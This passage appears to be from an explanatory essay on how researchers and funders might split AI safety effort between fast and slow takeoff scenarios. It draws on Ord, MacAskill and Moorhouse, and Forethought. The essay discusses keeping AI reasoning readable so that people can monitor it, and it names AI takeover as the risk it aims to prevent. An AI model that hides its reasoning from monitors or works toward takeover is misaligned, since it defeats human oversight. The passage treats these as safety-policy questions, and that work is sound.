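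Readable reasoning belongs in both groups because developers already have this safeguard and mostly need to avoid losing it. Ord wants to ban AI that reasons in a form people can't monitor. He thinks research that offers developers a significant advantage for giving up readable reasoning could be among the most harmful ever done. Laboratories already seem reluctant to train it away, so a shared rule might require little sacrifice from them now. It would require more if a competitor found a much more efficient alternative.

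Low cost is also the best argument for some projects that help only in a fast takeoff. The two-scenario example assumed that both kinds of work cost the same, but a few dozen officials could write an emergency plan for far less than it costs to develop a new architecture. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend commitments that take effect only if a specified warning sign appears. Until then, the only expense is designing and running the tests for that sign. A government that thinks an explosion is unlikely can still accept such a commitment, just as it can insure a building against an unlikely fire.

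Other projects could do harm if the forecast behind them is wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that speeding up software progress now might make a later explosion less abrupt, because fewer improvements would be left for AI to find. If many improvements were still left, speeding up would mainly bring the danger closer. In the example, every unit of effort reduced the risk in both scenarios, but a funder should check whether that is true of a real project.

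People and money also suit different tasks. Forethought concludes, in what it calls a rough note, that experienced researchers and policymakers who want to prevent an AI takeover should mostly plan for fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, while funders should plan for a date nearer 2035. New organisations need time to hire and train people, so a large sum is hard to spend well in a year. Ord recommends that people specialise, with the field as a whole covering each plausible scenario. For example, a security engineer at an AI laboratory can improve its barriers this month, and would probably achieve less by spending half the week on treaty law.

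Funders could sensibly start with the strongest projects that help in both scenarios, until more money there would achieve less than it would elsewhere. After that, someone who thinks a slow takeoff is more likely should usually give more to architecture and deployment, but still fund cheap preparations that couldn't be made in time once an explosion had begun. Funders could also decide in advance when to change the split. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a point that marks the start of an explosion, such as when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. Projects that take years, such as treaties, would need the money well before that point.
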